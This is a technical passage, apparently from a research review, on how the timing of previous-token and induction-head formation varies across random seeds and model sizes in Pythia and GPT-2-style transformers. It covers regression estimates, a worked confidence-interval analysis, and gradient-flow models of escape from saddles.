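The runs agreed much less on where the heads formed. In the six-layer 14M model, Trott found the strongest previous-token heads in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Rivière and Trott found the same split for their strongest heads, with about half the runs in each group. Across the four sizes, such heads tended somewhat to form in the middle layers, but Trott concluded that their timing is systematic and their location is not.

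Runs can differ in which head within a layer does a given job, but this difference has no significance, because swapping two heads in the same layer, along with all their weights, doesn't change the model's output. The layer matters more, because a head can use only the output of earlier layers. If a previous-token head forms in layer 4 of a six-layer model, an induction head could use its output only in the last two layers.

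The number of heads also varies between runs. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) compares several seeds of a small transformer. Every run developed at least one previous-token head and one induction head, and two runs developed two of each.

### Copying a string of digits

Baherwani and colleagues measured when models learned to make a particular prediction, rather than when an attention head formed. They applied their digit test, in which the model has to complete a repeated run of digits with 9, to all fifty Pythia runs. At 160M and 410M, all ten runs at each size eventually succeeded, but at steps scattered through training. Smaller models tended to take longer, and some of their runs had still not succeeded by the final checkpoint.

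To find out what had changed in a successful run, they used the patching test, which imposes attention patterns from the first successful checkpoint on the one before it. An attention head's output on a prompt is the product SV, where S is the table of attention weights between positions and V holds the vectors of information that the head can move between positions. The test replaces S with the later checkpoint's table, S′, but keeps the earlier checkpoint's V, so the output becomes S′V.

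Baherwani and colleagues replaced the attention of each head in the earlier model and ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right answer. Replacing the attention of the top 16 together recovered most of the jump, so the earlier model could already do most of what the prompt required once its heads attended to the right positions. Replacing fewer heads' attention recovered less.

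This is good evidence that attention limited the model, but it doesn't isolate what the chosen heads had learned. A head's attention depends on the vectors it receives from earlier layers, so S′ also reflects changes elsewhere in the later model. Baherwani and colleagues also chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt, which makes a large recovery more likely. They first discarded heads whose attention to the first token had risen at every position, because many of the heads with the largest effects were turning into attention sinks.

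#### Runs that never succeed

Leaving out the runs that still fail at step 143,000 distorts the average most at small sizes, where failures are most common.

Suppose that six of ten runs learn to copy at steps 10,000, 20,000, 30,000, 40,000, 60,000 and 80,000, and the other four have not learned by the end of training at step 143,000. The mean of the six is 40,000. Counting the other four as 143,000 raises the mean to 81,200, but this is only a lower bound, since those runs might have needed far longer or might never have learned. The median of all ten is halfway between the fifth and sixth values, 60,000 and 80,000, so it is 70,000 regardless of when the other four would have learned. If fewer than half of the runs succeed, we can conclude only that the median is above 143,000.

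The safest way to compare model sizes is to report the median time together with the share of runs that succeeded by the end. Baherwani and colleagues plot failed runs as grey crosses and the average as a dashed line. If that average includes only successful runs, it is least reliable for the smallest models.

Baherwani and colleagues count a run as successful only if it gives the right answer at the final checkpoint, so a run that learned to copy and then lost the ability would count as never having learned. This is unlikely, because they checked that models do not revert after their first success. Small models are still worth checking for this, because van der Wal and colleagues found that multiple-choice accuracy fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410M.

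### Why both results can be true

Trott's curve rises as soon as any one head attends strongly to the preceding token. The digit 9 becomes the top prediction only when everything that the prompt requires is in place, including heads that find the right digit and an output strong enough to beat every other candidate. If T is the date of the correct prediction, C the date of the circuit and D the delay between them, then T = C + D and

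Var(T) = Var(C) + Var(D) + 2 Cov(C, D)

where Var is the variance across runs and Cov measures whether runs with late circuits also have long delays. If the delay varies by tens of thousands of steps, the dates of the prediction will be widely scattered even when every run forms its circuit between steps 1,000 and 2,000.

Other results from Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the delay is long. They also tested a prompt in which the word piece "atten" is followed by "tion" and later appears again, which is the A B … A pattern that defines induction. The models learned this pattern rather early, even at small sizes. The scattered dates in their main result come from the digits.

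They saw the same difference when they trained new 160M models on another collection of web text, mainly to study the effect of training on synthetic data first. For each of four seeds, they trained one model from scratch and two that had first been trained on different kinds of synthetic data. They tested these runs every ten steps, far more often than the released Pythia checkpoints allow. The "attention" pattern emerged, but none of the runs could copy the digits by step 5,000, whereas Trott saw previous-token heads begin to form around step 1,000. Baherwani and colleagues suspect that the change of data delayed the copying. Even so, digit copying is clearly a poor measure of when the circuit forms.

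Within a single run, the point in training when copying appears varies from prompt to prompt, so a test with one string of digits can't establish when the model learns to copy in general. All ten 410M runs succeeded on the main prompt, but only seven succeeded on every prompt in the follow-up test.

Different prompts did rely on some of the same heads. In the original 410M run, their lists of the 16 most influential heads had 10 in common. The average over the seven runs was about 6, well above chance, though in seed 9 it was only 2. Baherwani and colleagues speculate that one circuit does the copying while others detect when to use it, and that a model may learn to detect some prompts later than others. If so, part of the variation between seeds comes from how each run learned to handle one particular string.

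Runs can agree closely even when the measure is behaviour rather than attention. Rivière and Trott also tested whether their nine 14M runs preferred natural word order, such as "wooden beam" over "beam wooden". The preference changed sharply at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, and followed much the same course in every run. They averaged over many sentences, so no single prompt had much influence. Averaging over many copying prompts in the same way would be a fairer test of whether copying itself emerges at random.

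The most direct comparison between seeds for induction heads comes from Aoyama and colleagues, who dated the first bend in the prefix-matching curve. They trained three seeds in each of six settings, which ranged from 16 sequences of 64 tokens per step to 512 sequences of 1,024. The dates within each setting were close together, and their formula for predicting the date from batch size and context length worked well for every seed. This agrees with the results for previous-token heads, although three runs per setting give only a rough idea of the spread.

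## How timing changes with parameter count

Aoyama and colleagues left the number of parameters out of their formula for predicting when induction heads form, and found no significant effect when they tried including it. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) likewise found in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that circuits appear after similar amounts of text in small and large Pythia models. But Trott found that previous-token heads start to form earlier in larger models, and Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models learn to copy and do several related things earlier on average.

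### Similar token counts across the Pythia family

Tigges and colleagues studied four simple tasks throughout the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. In indirect object identification, the model should prefer "Mary" to "John" after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". In another task, the model had to give a possible end date, so any number above 32 is right after "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The other two tested pronouns and subject-verb agreement.

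For models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the researchers also searched each checkpoint for the circuit behind each task, meaning the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. They then scored the attention heads in that circuit for known roles. Besides induction heads, they looked for name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the end of the sentence, and successor heads, which favour the next item in a series, such as Friday after Thursday.

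In most of the models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training, and the ability to choose a later year appeared immediately afterward. Name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Trott summarises these and similar findings by saying that the first specialised circuits form between 2 and 10 billion tokens.

Such a range can hide a large effect of size. Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 2,000, so two models whose induction heads appear "soon after" 2 billion tokens could differ almost twofold in how many tokens they needed to form them. The method may also date some heads too late, because it counts an induction head only once it belongs to the circuit for one of the tasks. Tigges and colleagues warn that the circuits they found at early checkpoints, where the models perform poorly, are generally not meaningful.

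In the same study, larger models learned the tasks faster only up to a point. Models above 70 million parameters all learned the pronoun task at roughly the same rate, and those above 160 million all learned the date task at roughly the same rate. On indirect object identification, the models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest. The two largest, with 6.9 and 12 billion, had learning curves more like that of the 160-million-parameter model.

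Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn skills in order of how often they are needed in the training data. Every Pythia model trains on the same data, so every size would learn a given skill at about the same time. This could explain why the timing is so similar across sizes, but not why the two largest models were slower than the medium-sized ones.

### A formula without model size

Aoyama and colleagues give the number of updates (training steps) before induction heads start to form as

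U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the batch size in sequences and C is the context length in tokens. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by about 23%, and doubling the context length cuts it by about 35%. Since each update then covers twice as much text, the number of tokens still rises, by 55% and 30% respectively. A fair comparison between model sizes therefore has to hold both B and C fixed, as Pythia does.

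To fit the formula, they used 35 models, of which 29 were GPT-2-style models that they trained themselves and six were released Pythia models. They varied the context length at a batch size of 16 and the batch size at a context length of 1,024, leaving out the runs with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, in which no induction heads formed. For each remaining model, they took the first knot of the prefix-matching curve as the formation time. They then fitted the logarithm of that time with ordinary least squares, which turns the formula into a straight-line relation:

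ln U = 13.26 − 0.37 ln B − 0.62 ln C

The predicted and observed token counts have a correlation of 0.986. This somewhat overstates the formula's accuracy, because both counts are the number of updates multiplied by B × C, which varies about 4,000-fold across the models. In a harder test, Aoyama and colleagues predicted the number of updates for models left out of the fit. They did this five times, leaving out seven models each time, and the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variance.

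#### How much room the regression leaves for size

When Aoyama and colleagues added the logarithm of the parameter count to the regression, its coefficient was −0.0027, with a standard error of 0.063 and a p-value of 0.966. Taken at face value, this estimate implies that a model with ten times as many parameters would form induction heads 0.6% earlier. The coefficient was also statistically insignificant for three other measures of copying. For one of them, the average rank of the correct token among the model's predictions, the estimate implied later formation in larger models.

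The regression rules out a large effect of model size on formation time, but not a moderate one. The 95% confidence interval for the coefficient runs from −0.130 to 0.125, so a tenfold increase in size could bring formation forward by up to 26% or delay it by up to 33%. This supports a weaker claim than the one in the abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, where Aoyama and colleagues call the formation time "agnostic to model size".

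#### Six settings with three seeds each

Most of the 35 formation times come from one training run each, so Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of the settings with two more seeds. Their appendix gives means and standard deviations without a unit, but the values match base-10 logarithms of the number of updates. The table lists them converted to updates on that assumption, alongside the formula's predictions.

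| Batch size and context length | Published mean ± standard deviation | Mean in updates | Approximate coefficient of variation | Updates from the formula | Checkpoints on either side of the mean (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 and 64 | 4.308 ± 0.060 | 20,300 | 14% | 15,600 | 20 and 30 |
| 16 and 256 | 3.828 ± 0.064 | 6,700 | 15% | 6,600 | 20 and 30 |
| 16 and 1,024 | 3.507 ± 0.029 | 3,200 | 7% | 2,800 | 50 and 60 |
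| 16 and 2,048 | 3.458 ± 0.008 | 2,900 | 2% | 1,800 | 90 and 100 |
| 128 and 1,024 | 2.987 ± 0.023 | 970 | 5% | 1,300 | 100 and 200 |
| 512 and 1,024 | 2.910 ± 0.034 | 810 | 8% | 780 | 400 and 500 |

In every row, the estimated formation times vary less between seeds than the gap between neighbouring checkpoints. Differences this small can be estimated only by interpolating between checkpoints with the fitted curve, so the true variation could be larger.

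The formula's error is often larger than the variation between seeds. With a batch size of 16 and a context of 2,048, the three runs formed induction heads more than 50% later than predicted. Doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 reduced the number of updates needed by only about 11%, not the predicted 35%. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that longer contexts eventually stop helping because they also make the right earlier token harder to find, and they caution that the formula may hold only below that point. Such errors also make the estimate for model size less precise.

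### The prediction for Pythia

Pythia uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens in each update, so the formula gives

ln U = 13.26 − 0.37 ln 1,024 − 0.62 ln 2,048 = 13.26 − 2.56 − 4.73 = 5.97

U is therefore about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. The second digit isn't reliable, since the unrounded coefficients give 409. The figure also isn't an independent prediction, because the coefficients were fitted partly to six Pythia models. The six settings with three seeds are a better check because they include no Pythia models. The average of the formulas fitted to each seed gives about 330 updates for Pythia, or 0.7 billion tokens.

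These dates are well before the 2 billion tokens that Tigges and colleagues report. The choice of measure accounts for little of the gap. Prefix matching measures attention, which changes before the model's predictions do, so it could give earlier dates. But Aoyama and colleagues also fitted the formula to the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly, and those coefficients give only about 450 updates.

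The main reason is probably that the first knot marks the start of the climb. Suppose a head's score stays at zero until step 400 and then rises by 0.6 every 1,000 steps. The first knot is at step 400, but the score doesn't reach 0.3 until step 900 or 0.6 until step 1,400 (2.9 billion tokens). A researcher who waits for a high score will therefore report a formation time two or three times later than one who looks for the first rise.

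### Earlier onsets in larger models

In Trott's regression, the coefficient for the logarithm of the parameter count is −0.18, with a standard error of 0.05. This makes sense if the onset is also a logarithm, but not if it is in plain training steps, because checkpoints hundreds of steps apart couldn't reveal a difference of a fifth of a step. If both logarithms have the same base, the onset comes 34% earlier with ten times as many parameters, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17 to 47%.

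On this reading, going from 14 to 410 million parameters would make the onset about 45% earlier. If the smaller model's heads began to form at step 1,900, the larger model's would begin at about step 1,040. Both steps fall between the same two Pythia checkpoints, so researchers comparing the models by eye could easily miss the difference.

The onset figure depends partly on when the heads begin to form and partly on how steeply their score then rises. Trott measures how much the highest previous-token score rises from one tested checkpoint to the next, relative to the change in the logarithm of the step. The onset is the earliest step at which this rate passes a threshold, averaged over thresholds from 0.01 to 0.3. If the scores of two models start to rise at the same step, the model with the steeper curve passes the higher thresholds sooner and gets an earlier onset. Trott found steeper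 curves and higher peaks in larger models.

Trott's 36 runs also provide limited evidence about the effect of size, because they cover only four sizes, with nine repeats of each. Anything else that changed steadily from the smallest model to the largest could produce the same trend.

#### Copying, lists and names

Besides testing whether a model could copy digits and complete a repeated word, Baherwani and colleagues tested whether it could continue a numbered list and identify an indirect object. Larger models passed these tests earlier on average, and more of their runs eventually passed. If the averages leave out the runs that never passed, the difference between sizes is larger than the plots show.

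The effect of size may not come from induction heads. Even small models learned rather early to complete a repeated word, the simplest test of induction. Predicting the correct name was much harder. Baherwani and colleagues note that most seeds often fail this second test even at about the size of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters. Tigges and colleagues found that the 160-million-parameter Pythia model learned the task, but they compared only the scores of the two names, and a model can score "Mary" above "John" while scoring some other word above both.

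A larger model may form its induction circuit no sooner than a smaller one but need less training to turn the circuit's output into a correct prediction.

### Whether more heads mean more chances

Larger models usually have more attention heads. If each head starts from different random weights and has its own chance of becoming an induction head, a model with more heads is more likely to include a head that starts close to becoming one. Singh and colleagues' experiments fit this idea, since the head that learned fastest when trained alone was also the first to emerge when all eight heads trained together.

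Baherwani and colleagues tested the effect of more attention heads on two artificial tasks. The first, the linear map, starts with a row of 16 random bits. Each bit of the next row depends on whether the sum of three particular bits in the first row is odd or even, and a one-layer transformer has to learn which three. In the second, which uses cellular automata, each cell of the next row depends on three neighbouring cells according to a lookup table. A four-layer transformer has to learn to locate those cells and to infer from the sequence which of many tables applies.

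Adding heads of a fixed size lowered the final loss on both tasks, but it also made the networks wider. Baherwani and colleagues therefore ran another sweep that divided a fixed total width of 128 among 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 heads. Networks with 128 one-dimensional heads still learned the linear map quickly, but they learned the cellular automata much more slowly than networks with fewer, larger heads, probably because each head needed enough dimensions to store information about the table.

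Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for the right pattern independently. The independence is incomplete, because in their one-layer network trained on the linear map, two heads learned a single row of the map together during one sudden drop in the loss. They also warn that induction heads may behave differently, because the patterns in both tasks depend on fixed positions, whereas an induction head has to find a matching token wherever it occurs.

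#### The earliest of H heads

A simple calculation shows how much extra chances could help. In the simplest model of escape from a saddle under gradient flow, a head begins with a small random component along the direction out of the saddle. This component grows exponentially until it is large enough to affect the loss. The time it takes is

T = (1/λ) ln(c / (σ|Z|))

where λ is the growth rate, c is the size at which the head has formed, σ is the typical starting amplitude, and Z is a draw from the standard normal distribution. Of H independent heads, the one with the largest |Z| forms first. Since the probability that all H values stay below m is P(|Z| < m)^H, the median of the largest value is the m for which

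P(|Z| < m) = 0.5^(1/H)

If c/σ is 1,000, the median time for one head (m = 0.67) is ln(1,000/0.67), or about 7.30 in units of 1/λ. For 16 heads (m = 2.03), it is 6.20, about 15% earlier.

| Number of heads | Median of the largest starting amplitude (in units of σ) | Median time (in units of 1/λ) | Earlier than one head by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 7.30 | – |
| 4 | 1.41 | 6.57 | 10% |
| 16 | 2.03 | 6.20 | 15% |
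| 384 | 3.12 | 5.77 | 21% |

Adding heads soon stops making much difference to when the circuit forms. The largest of many normal draws grows very slowly with the number of draws, and the formula takes the logarithm of that largest value. Going from 16 heads to 384 makes the median formation time only 7% earlier.

This is an illustration, not an estimate for language models, because c/σ is arbitrary. It also assumes that every head has the same growth rate and starting scale, that heads don't affect one another, and that one successful head is enough, although an induction circuit needs a pair. More heads would give more possible pairs, but pairs that share a head aren't independent.

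The starting scale could also change with size, since wider networks often start with smaller individual weights. If that made the starting amplitude four times smaller, the median time would rise by ln 4, or 1.39, which is more than the 1.10 saved by going from one head to 16.

Aoyama and colleagues' GPT-2 models provide a rough test in real text. The smallest has 16 heads (two layers of eight), and the largest has 384 (24 layers of 16). The calculation predicts that the largest would form induction heads about 7% earlier than the smallest. Their confidence interval for that difference in size runs from 22% earlier to 28% later, so the result neither supports nor rules out the idea.

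Pythia offers a cleaner comparison, because its one-billion-parameter model has fewer heads than its 410-million-parameter model (128 against 384) and the same peak learning rate. If head count mattered more than parameter count, the 410-million-parameter model should form its circuit first. But the calculation puts the difference at only about 2%, which is far too small to see when each checkpoint has twice the step count of the one before. Under these assumptions, the extra chances of early formation that come with more heads can't account for an effect as large as Trott's.

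### How the results could fit together

The two regressions disagree less than their headline results suggest, because both confidence intervals include heads forming 17 to 26% earlier in a model with ten times as many parameters. But the estimates differ by a little more than two standard errors, which would be somewhat surprising if both groups had measured the same thing.

One regression dates previous-token heads and the other dates induction heads. They also treat the steepness of the curve differently. In the earlier example, a head starts to climb at step 400 and reaches a score of 0.3 at step 900. In a smaller model, a head that starts at the same step but climbs half as fast reaches 0.3 only at step 1,400. A regression on the first knot, which is at step 400 for both, would find no effect of size, while one based on thresholds would find that the larger model reaches 0.3 500 steps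 earlier. Aoyama and colleagues showed that the start and steepness of the climb can vary separately. When they increased the share of training passages with repeated word pairs, the curves became steeper, but the first knot did not move significantly.

Parameter count is also a poor description of how the models differ, because depth often changes with it, and deeper networks don't always learn faster. In Baherwani and colleagues' experiments, a one-layer network reliably learned the linear map, but networks with 8 or 12 layers hadn't learned it after 10,000 steps. On cellular automata, however, deeper networks learned faster and better.

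The learning rate also changes with model size. In the Pythia suite, its peak falls from 0.001 at 70 million parameters to 0.0003 at 410 million and 0.00012 at 12 billion. During warm-up, the cumulative learning rate grows with the square of the number of steps, so a model whose peak is 3.3 times lower needs about 1.8 times as many steps to reach the same total. By this calculation, the 410-million-parameter model should form its induction heads much later than the 70-million-parameter one.

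Trott found the reverse, so the larger models would need some other advantage that outweighs their lower learning rate. The figure of 1.8 is only a guide, because Pythia's optimiser rescales the gradients and doesn't follow gradient flow exactly. But the same balance could explain why the largest models in Tigges and colleagues' study lost their lead, if their size couldn't make up for their lower learning rates.

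Aoyama and colleagues avoided this problem in their own models by keeping the peak learning rate at 0.0005, but they then combined those models with Pythia in one regression. Their models also formed induction heads after warm-up had ended, while the formula places Pythia's first knot well within warm-up. A separate regression on the GPT-2 models would show whether size matters when the learning rate stays the same, though depth and the number of heads would still vary together.

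A direct test would vary width, depth and the number of heads one at a time, with the same learning-rate schedule and closely spaced checkpoints. If formation times vary by 10% between seeds, three or four runs per size should be enough to detect a difference as large as Trott's 34%. An 80% chance of detecting the 7% difference predicted between models with 384 and 16 heads would require about 30 runs of each model.

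## What gradient flow predicts when only the starting weights are random

Under gradient flow, a run's formation time depends only on its starting weights. To predict the spread across seeds, we therefore need a distribution of starting weights and a rule for how long a run stays near a saddle from a given start. The predicted spread depends heavily on the rule. If two weights have to grow together, random starts make formation times vary by perhaps 15%. If three weights have to grow together and start equal to one another, every run in the slowest quarter takes at least 3.6 times as long as any run in the fastest quarter.

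### Two escape laws

The two-weight loss from the beginning, L = ½(1 − ab)², gives the first rule. While a and b are both small, gradient flow reduces to da/dt ≈ b and db/dt ≈ a. The sum a + b then grows in proportion to itself, while the difference a − b dies away. Let v be the distance that the weights have moved from the saddle along the growing direction. It follows

dv/dt = λv, so v(t) = v₀e^(λt)

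The growth rate λ depends on how steeply the loss curves downward at the saddle, and v₀ is the starting amplitude. The plateau ends when v reaches c, the size at which the loss visibly falls, so its length T follows the formula already used for competing heads:

T = (1/λ) ln(c/v₀)

A start ten times smaller adds 2.3/λ to the plateau, however long the plateau already was.

The second rule applies when nothing improves until three weights have grown. An attention head without the usual softmax (the step that turns attention scores into shares adding up to 1) has an output proportional to the product of its value, key and query weights. The value weight sets what the head passes on. If each is a single number, v, k and q, then near zero

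dv/dt = λkq, dk/dt = λvq, dq/dt = λvk

If all three start equal they stay equal, and the system collapses to one equation, dv/dt = λv². Dividing by v² and integrating from v₀ to c gives

T = (1/λ)(1/v₀ − 1/c) ≈ 1/(λv₀) when v₀ is much smaller than c

The constant λ now sets the strength of the coupling, and the growth rate is λv, which is tiny at the start. If the starting weights are ten times smaller, the plateau lasts ten times longer.

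An induction head could plausibly follow either law. Singh and colleagues held chosen activations fixed during training and found three subcircuits that interact to produce the head, which looks like the three-weight case. But if one of the three is already useful for something else, it will have grown earlier, and the other two will follow the first law.

In both laws λ comes from the data and the architecture, so it is the same for every seed of a model. It can differ a lot between datasets. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, for instance, which appeared in 2026, reports that a GPT-2 model left its plateau sooner when it trained on three families of functions together than on any one alone.<br>

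*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) used a mixture of linear functions, sparse linear functions and a simple kind of nonlinear function. A comparison between seeds therefore has to keep the data distribution fixed, as the Pythia runs do.

### The spread that each law predicts

To turn either law into a distribution, we again set v₀ = σ|Z|, now with one standard normal draw Z per seed. We calculated the figures below from the two laws; they are not published results.

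Under the first law,

T = (1/λ)[ln(c/σ) − ln|Z|]

The seed affects only the last term. The standard deviation of ln|Z| is π/√8, or 1.11, so the standard deviation of T is 1.11/λ whatever σ is. The mean of ln|Z| is −0.635, so the mean of T is (1/λ)[ln(c/σ) + 0.635]. If c/σ is 1,000, the coefficient of variation of T is 1.11/7.54, or about 15%. It is about 21% when c/σ is 100 and about 8% when c/σ is a million. Smaller starting weights lengthen the plateau but leave the standard deviation of T unchanged, so the relative spread falls.

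Under the second law, T = 1/(λσ|Z|), so σ does not affect the relative spread of T. A quarter of draws have |Z| below 0.319 and another quarter have |Z| above 1.150, so the upper quartile of T is about 3.6 times the lower (1.150/0.319).

The mean of T is infinite. The chance that |Z| falls below a small number z is about 0.8z, so a plateau ten times as long is about a tenth as likely, and each tenfold range of lengths adds the same amount to the mean. The average over a finite set of seeds is finite, but it tends to rise as more seeds are added because the slowest run dominates it. The coefficient of variation is therefore undefined, and quartiles are a better summary.

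| Share of runs that have escaped | Time relative to the median, first law (c/σ = 1,000) | Time relative to the median, second law |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| 25% | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 2.1 |
| 90% | 1.23 | 5.4 |
| 99% | 1.55 | 54 |

If more than three weights have to grow from equal starting values, the spread widens further. With four weights, the growth equation is dv/dt = λv³, T is proportional to 1/v₀², and the ratio between the quartiles is about 13.

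### Starts with the wrong sign

Writing v₀ as σ|Z| assumes that the sign of the start doesn't matter, which is true for two weights. If a + b starts negative, both weights move in the negative direction and settle at a = b = −1, where the product is again 1. If a and b start as independent normal variables, the amplitude along the growing direction is also normally distributed, so the first law needs no further assumption.

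For three equal weights the sign is decisive. With v₀ negative, dv/dt = λv² is still positive, so v rises towards zero, but it slows down as it gets there:

v(t) = −|v₀| / (1 + λ|v₀|t)

It never reaches zero. If Z could take either sign, half of all runs would stay on the plateau forever.

This happens only because of the equal starts. In the three-weight system, v², k² and q² all change at the same rate, 2λvkq, so the differences between them stay constant throughout training. Suppose v starts negative and smaller in size than k and q, which are positive. All three shrink at first, but k and q can't reach zero, because their squares always exceed v² by a fixed amount. So v keeps rising and crosses zero, and from then on all three grow.

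The table gives exact escape times for some starts of this kind, assuming c is very large. The starts are in units of σ and the times in units of 1/(λσ).

| Starting v, k and q | Time to escape |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.5, 1, 1 | 1.2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1.6 |
| −0.5, 1, 1 | 2.4 |
| −0.99, 1, 1 | 21 |
| −1, 1, 1 | never |

A wrong sign usually delays escape from the plateau, but the delay is extreme only when the weights are almost exactly balanced. A weight that starts at zero also causes little delay, whereas the one-variable law gives an infinite plateau for v₀ = 0. If v, k and q are independent normal draws, the mean escape time is finite, because very long plateaus require all three to be tiny or to cancel almost exactly, and such starts are too rare to make the mean diverge. The infinite mean therefore comes from assuming equal starting weights, not from three-weight products in general.

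### Solved models of linear attention

Both laws appear in models whose training path researchers have derived mathematically. *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studies a single layer of attention without the softmax. Each training sequence contains N example pairs (x, y), where y is a weighted sum of the D entries of x, followed by a new x whose y the model must predict. The weights in this sum change from one sequence to the next, so the model has to infer them from the examples. This task is closer to few-shot learning than to copying, and the model has no previous-token head, so it can show how attention weights escape a saddle but not how an induction circuit forms.

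#### Merged key and query weights

A head uses its key and query matrices only through their product, and theorists often train that product directly as one matrix. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) derived gradient flow equations for a single layer of linear attention and established what such a model converges to. Zhang and colleagues later also worked out how the model changes during training.

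With merged weights, the prediction is a product of two trainable factors, the value weight and the key-query matrix. The loss has one plateau and one sudden drop, and the plateau lasts approximately

T ≈ (τ/‖Λ²‖) ln(1/w_init)

where τ is a time constant set by the learning rate, Λ is the covariance matrix of the inputs (a table of how much they vary in each direction), ‖Λ²‖ is the overall size of its square, and w_init is the length of one layer's vector of starting weights. This is the first law with λ = ‖Λ²‖/τ. In one of their examples the inputs vary by 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 along four directions. That gives ‖Λ²‖ ≈ 0.19, so a start ten times smaller adds about 12τ to the plateau.

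The starting weights in this model are small and random, except for some that the task doesn't need, which start at zero and stay there. The formula depends on the random weights only through a single number, w_init. For inputs that vary equally in all directions, Zhang and colleagues also found the whole loss curve in the limit of very small starting weights. The curve is S-shaped and again depends on the starting weights only through w_init, so two seeds with the same w_init would follow the same curve.

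#### Separate key and query weights

Real transformers train the key and query matrices separately. In the simplest model that does this, each head has one value weight v, one key vector **k** and one query vector **q**. The loss falls in D drops separated by plateaus. At each drop, one head learns one principal direction of the inputs, and the first direction learned is usually the one in which the inputs vary most.

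Let μ be the variance of the inputs along that direction (an eigenvalue of Λ). Zhang and colleagues reduce the growth of the head to

τ dv/dt = μ²v² − μ³(1 + (1 + s)/N)v⁵

where s stands for the total variance of the inputs divided by μ. While v is small, the last term is negligible and the equation is the second law with λ = μ²/τ. The last term stops the growth once the head has learned its direction. Directions with less variance take longer, in proportion to 1/μ², so a direction with variance 0.1 takes 16 times as long as one with 0.4 from the same start.

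In six runs from different random starts, the heights of the plateaus matched the theory, which computes them from the data alone. The theory can't compute the lengths of the plateaus this way, because they depend on the starting value v₀, which the equation for v doesn't supply.

The reduction to one equation assumes that the value weight and the key and query vectors of a head have equal lengths. Zhang and colleagues justify this with the conservation rule from the three-weight example. The differences between the squared lengths never change, so they become negligible once the weights have grown far beyond their starting size. This is a good reason to trust the equation during the drop, but a weaker one during the plateau, where most of T accumulates, because the weights are still about as small as they began and the differences are as large as the weights themselves.

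Heads with more than one key-query pair depart from the second law sooner. All the pairs in a head share one value weight, which is already large once the first pair has grown. The next pair then needs only two factors to grow, so it grows exponentially and fast. With eight-dimensional inputs, Zhang and colleagues saw eight plateaus when each head had one pair, four clear ones with two pairs, and two with four pairs. The long plateaus occurred only when a new head had to start growing.

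Zhang and colleagues also varied the size of the starting weights, and larger ones shortened the plateaus in both models. For the merged model, a plot of 2,000 steps covered scales from 0.1 down to one millionth. The separate model needed 10,000 steps for scales from 0.8 down to only 0.02, as one would expect if T grows with 1/v₀ rather than log(1/v₀). At the largest scales, the plateau vanished and the loss decayed smoothly from the start. They report that starting weights used in practice often fall between these extremes, so a formula for very small starting weights may not fit a real language model closely.

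#### Equal starts by assumption

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, state the equal-starts condition openly. They analyse the same attention model and assume that the value, key and query weights of head j all begin at the same tiny number ε_j. They also assume that each head already points along its own principal direction. The equations then separate into one per head,

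dv/dt = v²(μ² − μμ̂v³)

where μ̂ is a constant close to μ² when the context is long. The plateau lasts T ≈ 1/(μ²ε_j), or 1/(λ²ε) in the paper's notation, where λ is the variance.

This assumption removes the random mismatches within a head, and with them the mechanism that lets a head recover from a bad start. The number ε_j may differ between heads and between seeds, so T can still vary. Drawing ε_j as σ|Z| gives the wide distribution of the second law.

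Assigning each head to a direction in advance can also change the order in which the directions are learned. For variances of 0.4 and 0.3, the second direction would be learned first whenever its head started more than (0.4/0.3)², or 1.78, times as large as the first direction's head. If both starts were drawn as σ|Z|, that would happen with about a third of seeds. A head with an unrestricted random start has some component along every direction, and the component with the largest variance grows fastest, which favours the usual order. Dragutinović and colleagues suggest for this reason that the assumption may be unnecessary under gradient flow. It may well be unnecessary for predicting which direction a head learns, but it does affect when the head learns it.

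Their main subject is Muon, an optimiser that rescales each update to be equally large in every direction in which it acts. In an idealised continuous version, each weight grows at a constant speed, dv/dt = 1, until it reaches its final value. The time this takes is the final value minus v₀, so a tiny random start makes almost no difference. The same starting weights can therefore produce a 3.6-fold range of times under one optimiser and almost no range under another. This is a reason for caution with Pythia, whose optimiser also rescales gradients, though differently.

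### Starts at exactly zero

Some theories remove the randomness by starting every weight at zero. This works only because zero isn't a saddle in their models, since a run that starts exactly on a saddle never leaves it.

Muşat and colleagues assumed that only the starting weights are random in their analysis of the induction head. Their model receives N items, each followed by its label, then one of the items again, and must give that item's label. The weights for the circuit's three links are α for attending to the preceding item, β for matching and γ for copying.

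Their proof relies on the weights starting at zero. Rotating the items or labels doesn't change the distribution of the data, so the average gradient can't single out a direction unless the weights already do. Weights that start at zero don't, which is why 19 numbers are enough to describe all 28D² of them throughout training. A random start breaks this symmetry immediately, although Muşat and colleagues found weights with the predicted structure at the end of training with ordinary noisy gradients. When they trained only α, β and γ, the induction head emerged slightly sooner than when they trained all 19 parameters.

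With γ at zero, the model outputs nothing, so changing α or β has no effect. But γ can start to grow at once, because the untrained model spreads its attention evenly over all 2N + 1 positions. These include the right label, so copying a little of everything reduces the loss. Once γ has grown, β can begin to help, followed by α, which is useful only through β. Muşat and colleagues prove that the three weights emerge in a fixed order, and that the total time they take grows with the square of the context length.

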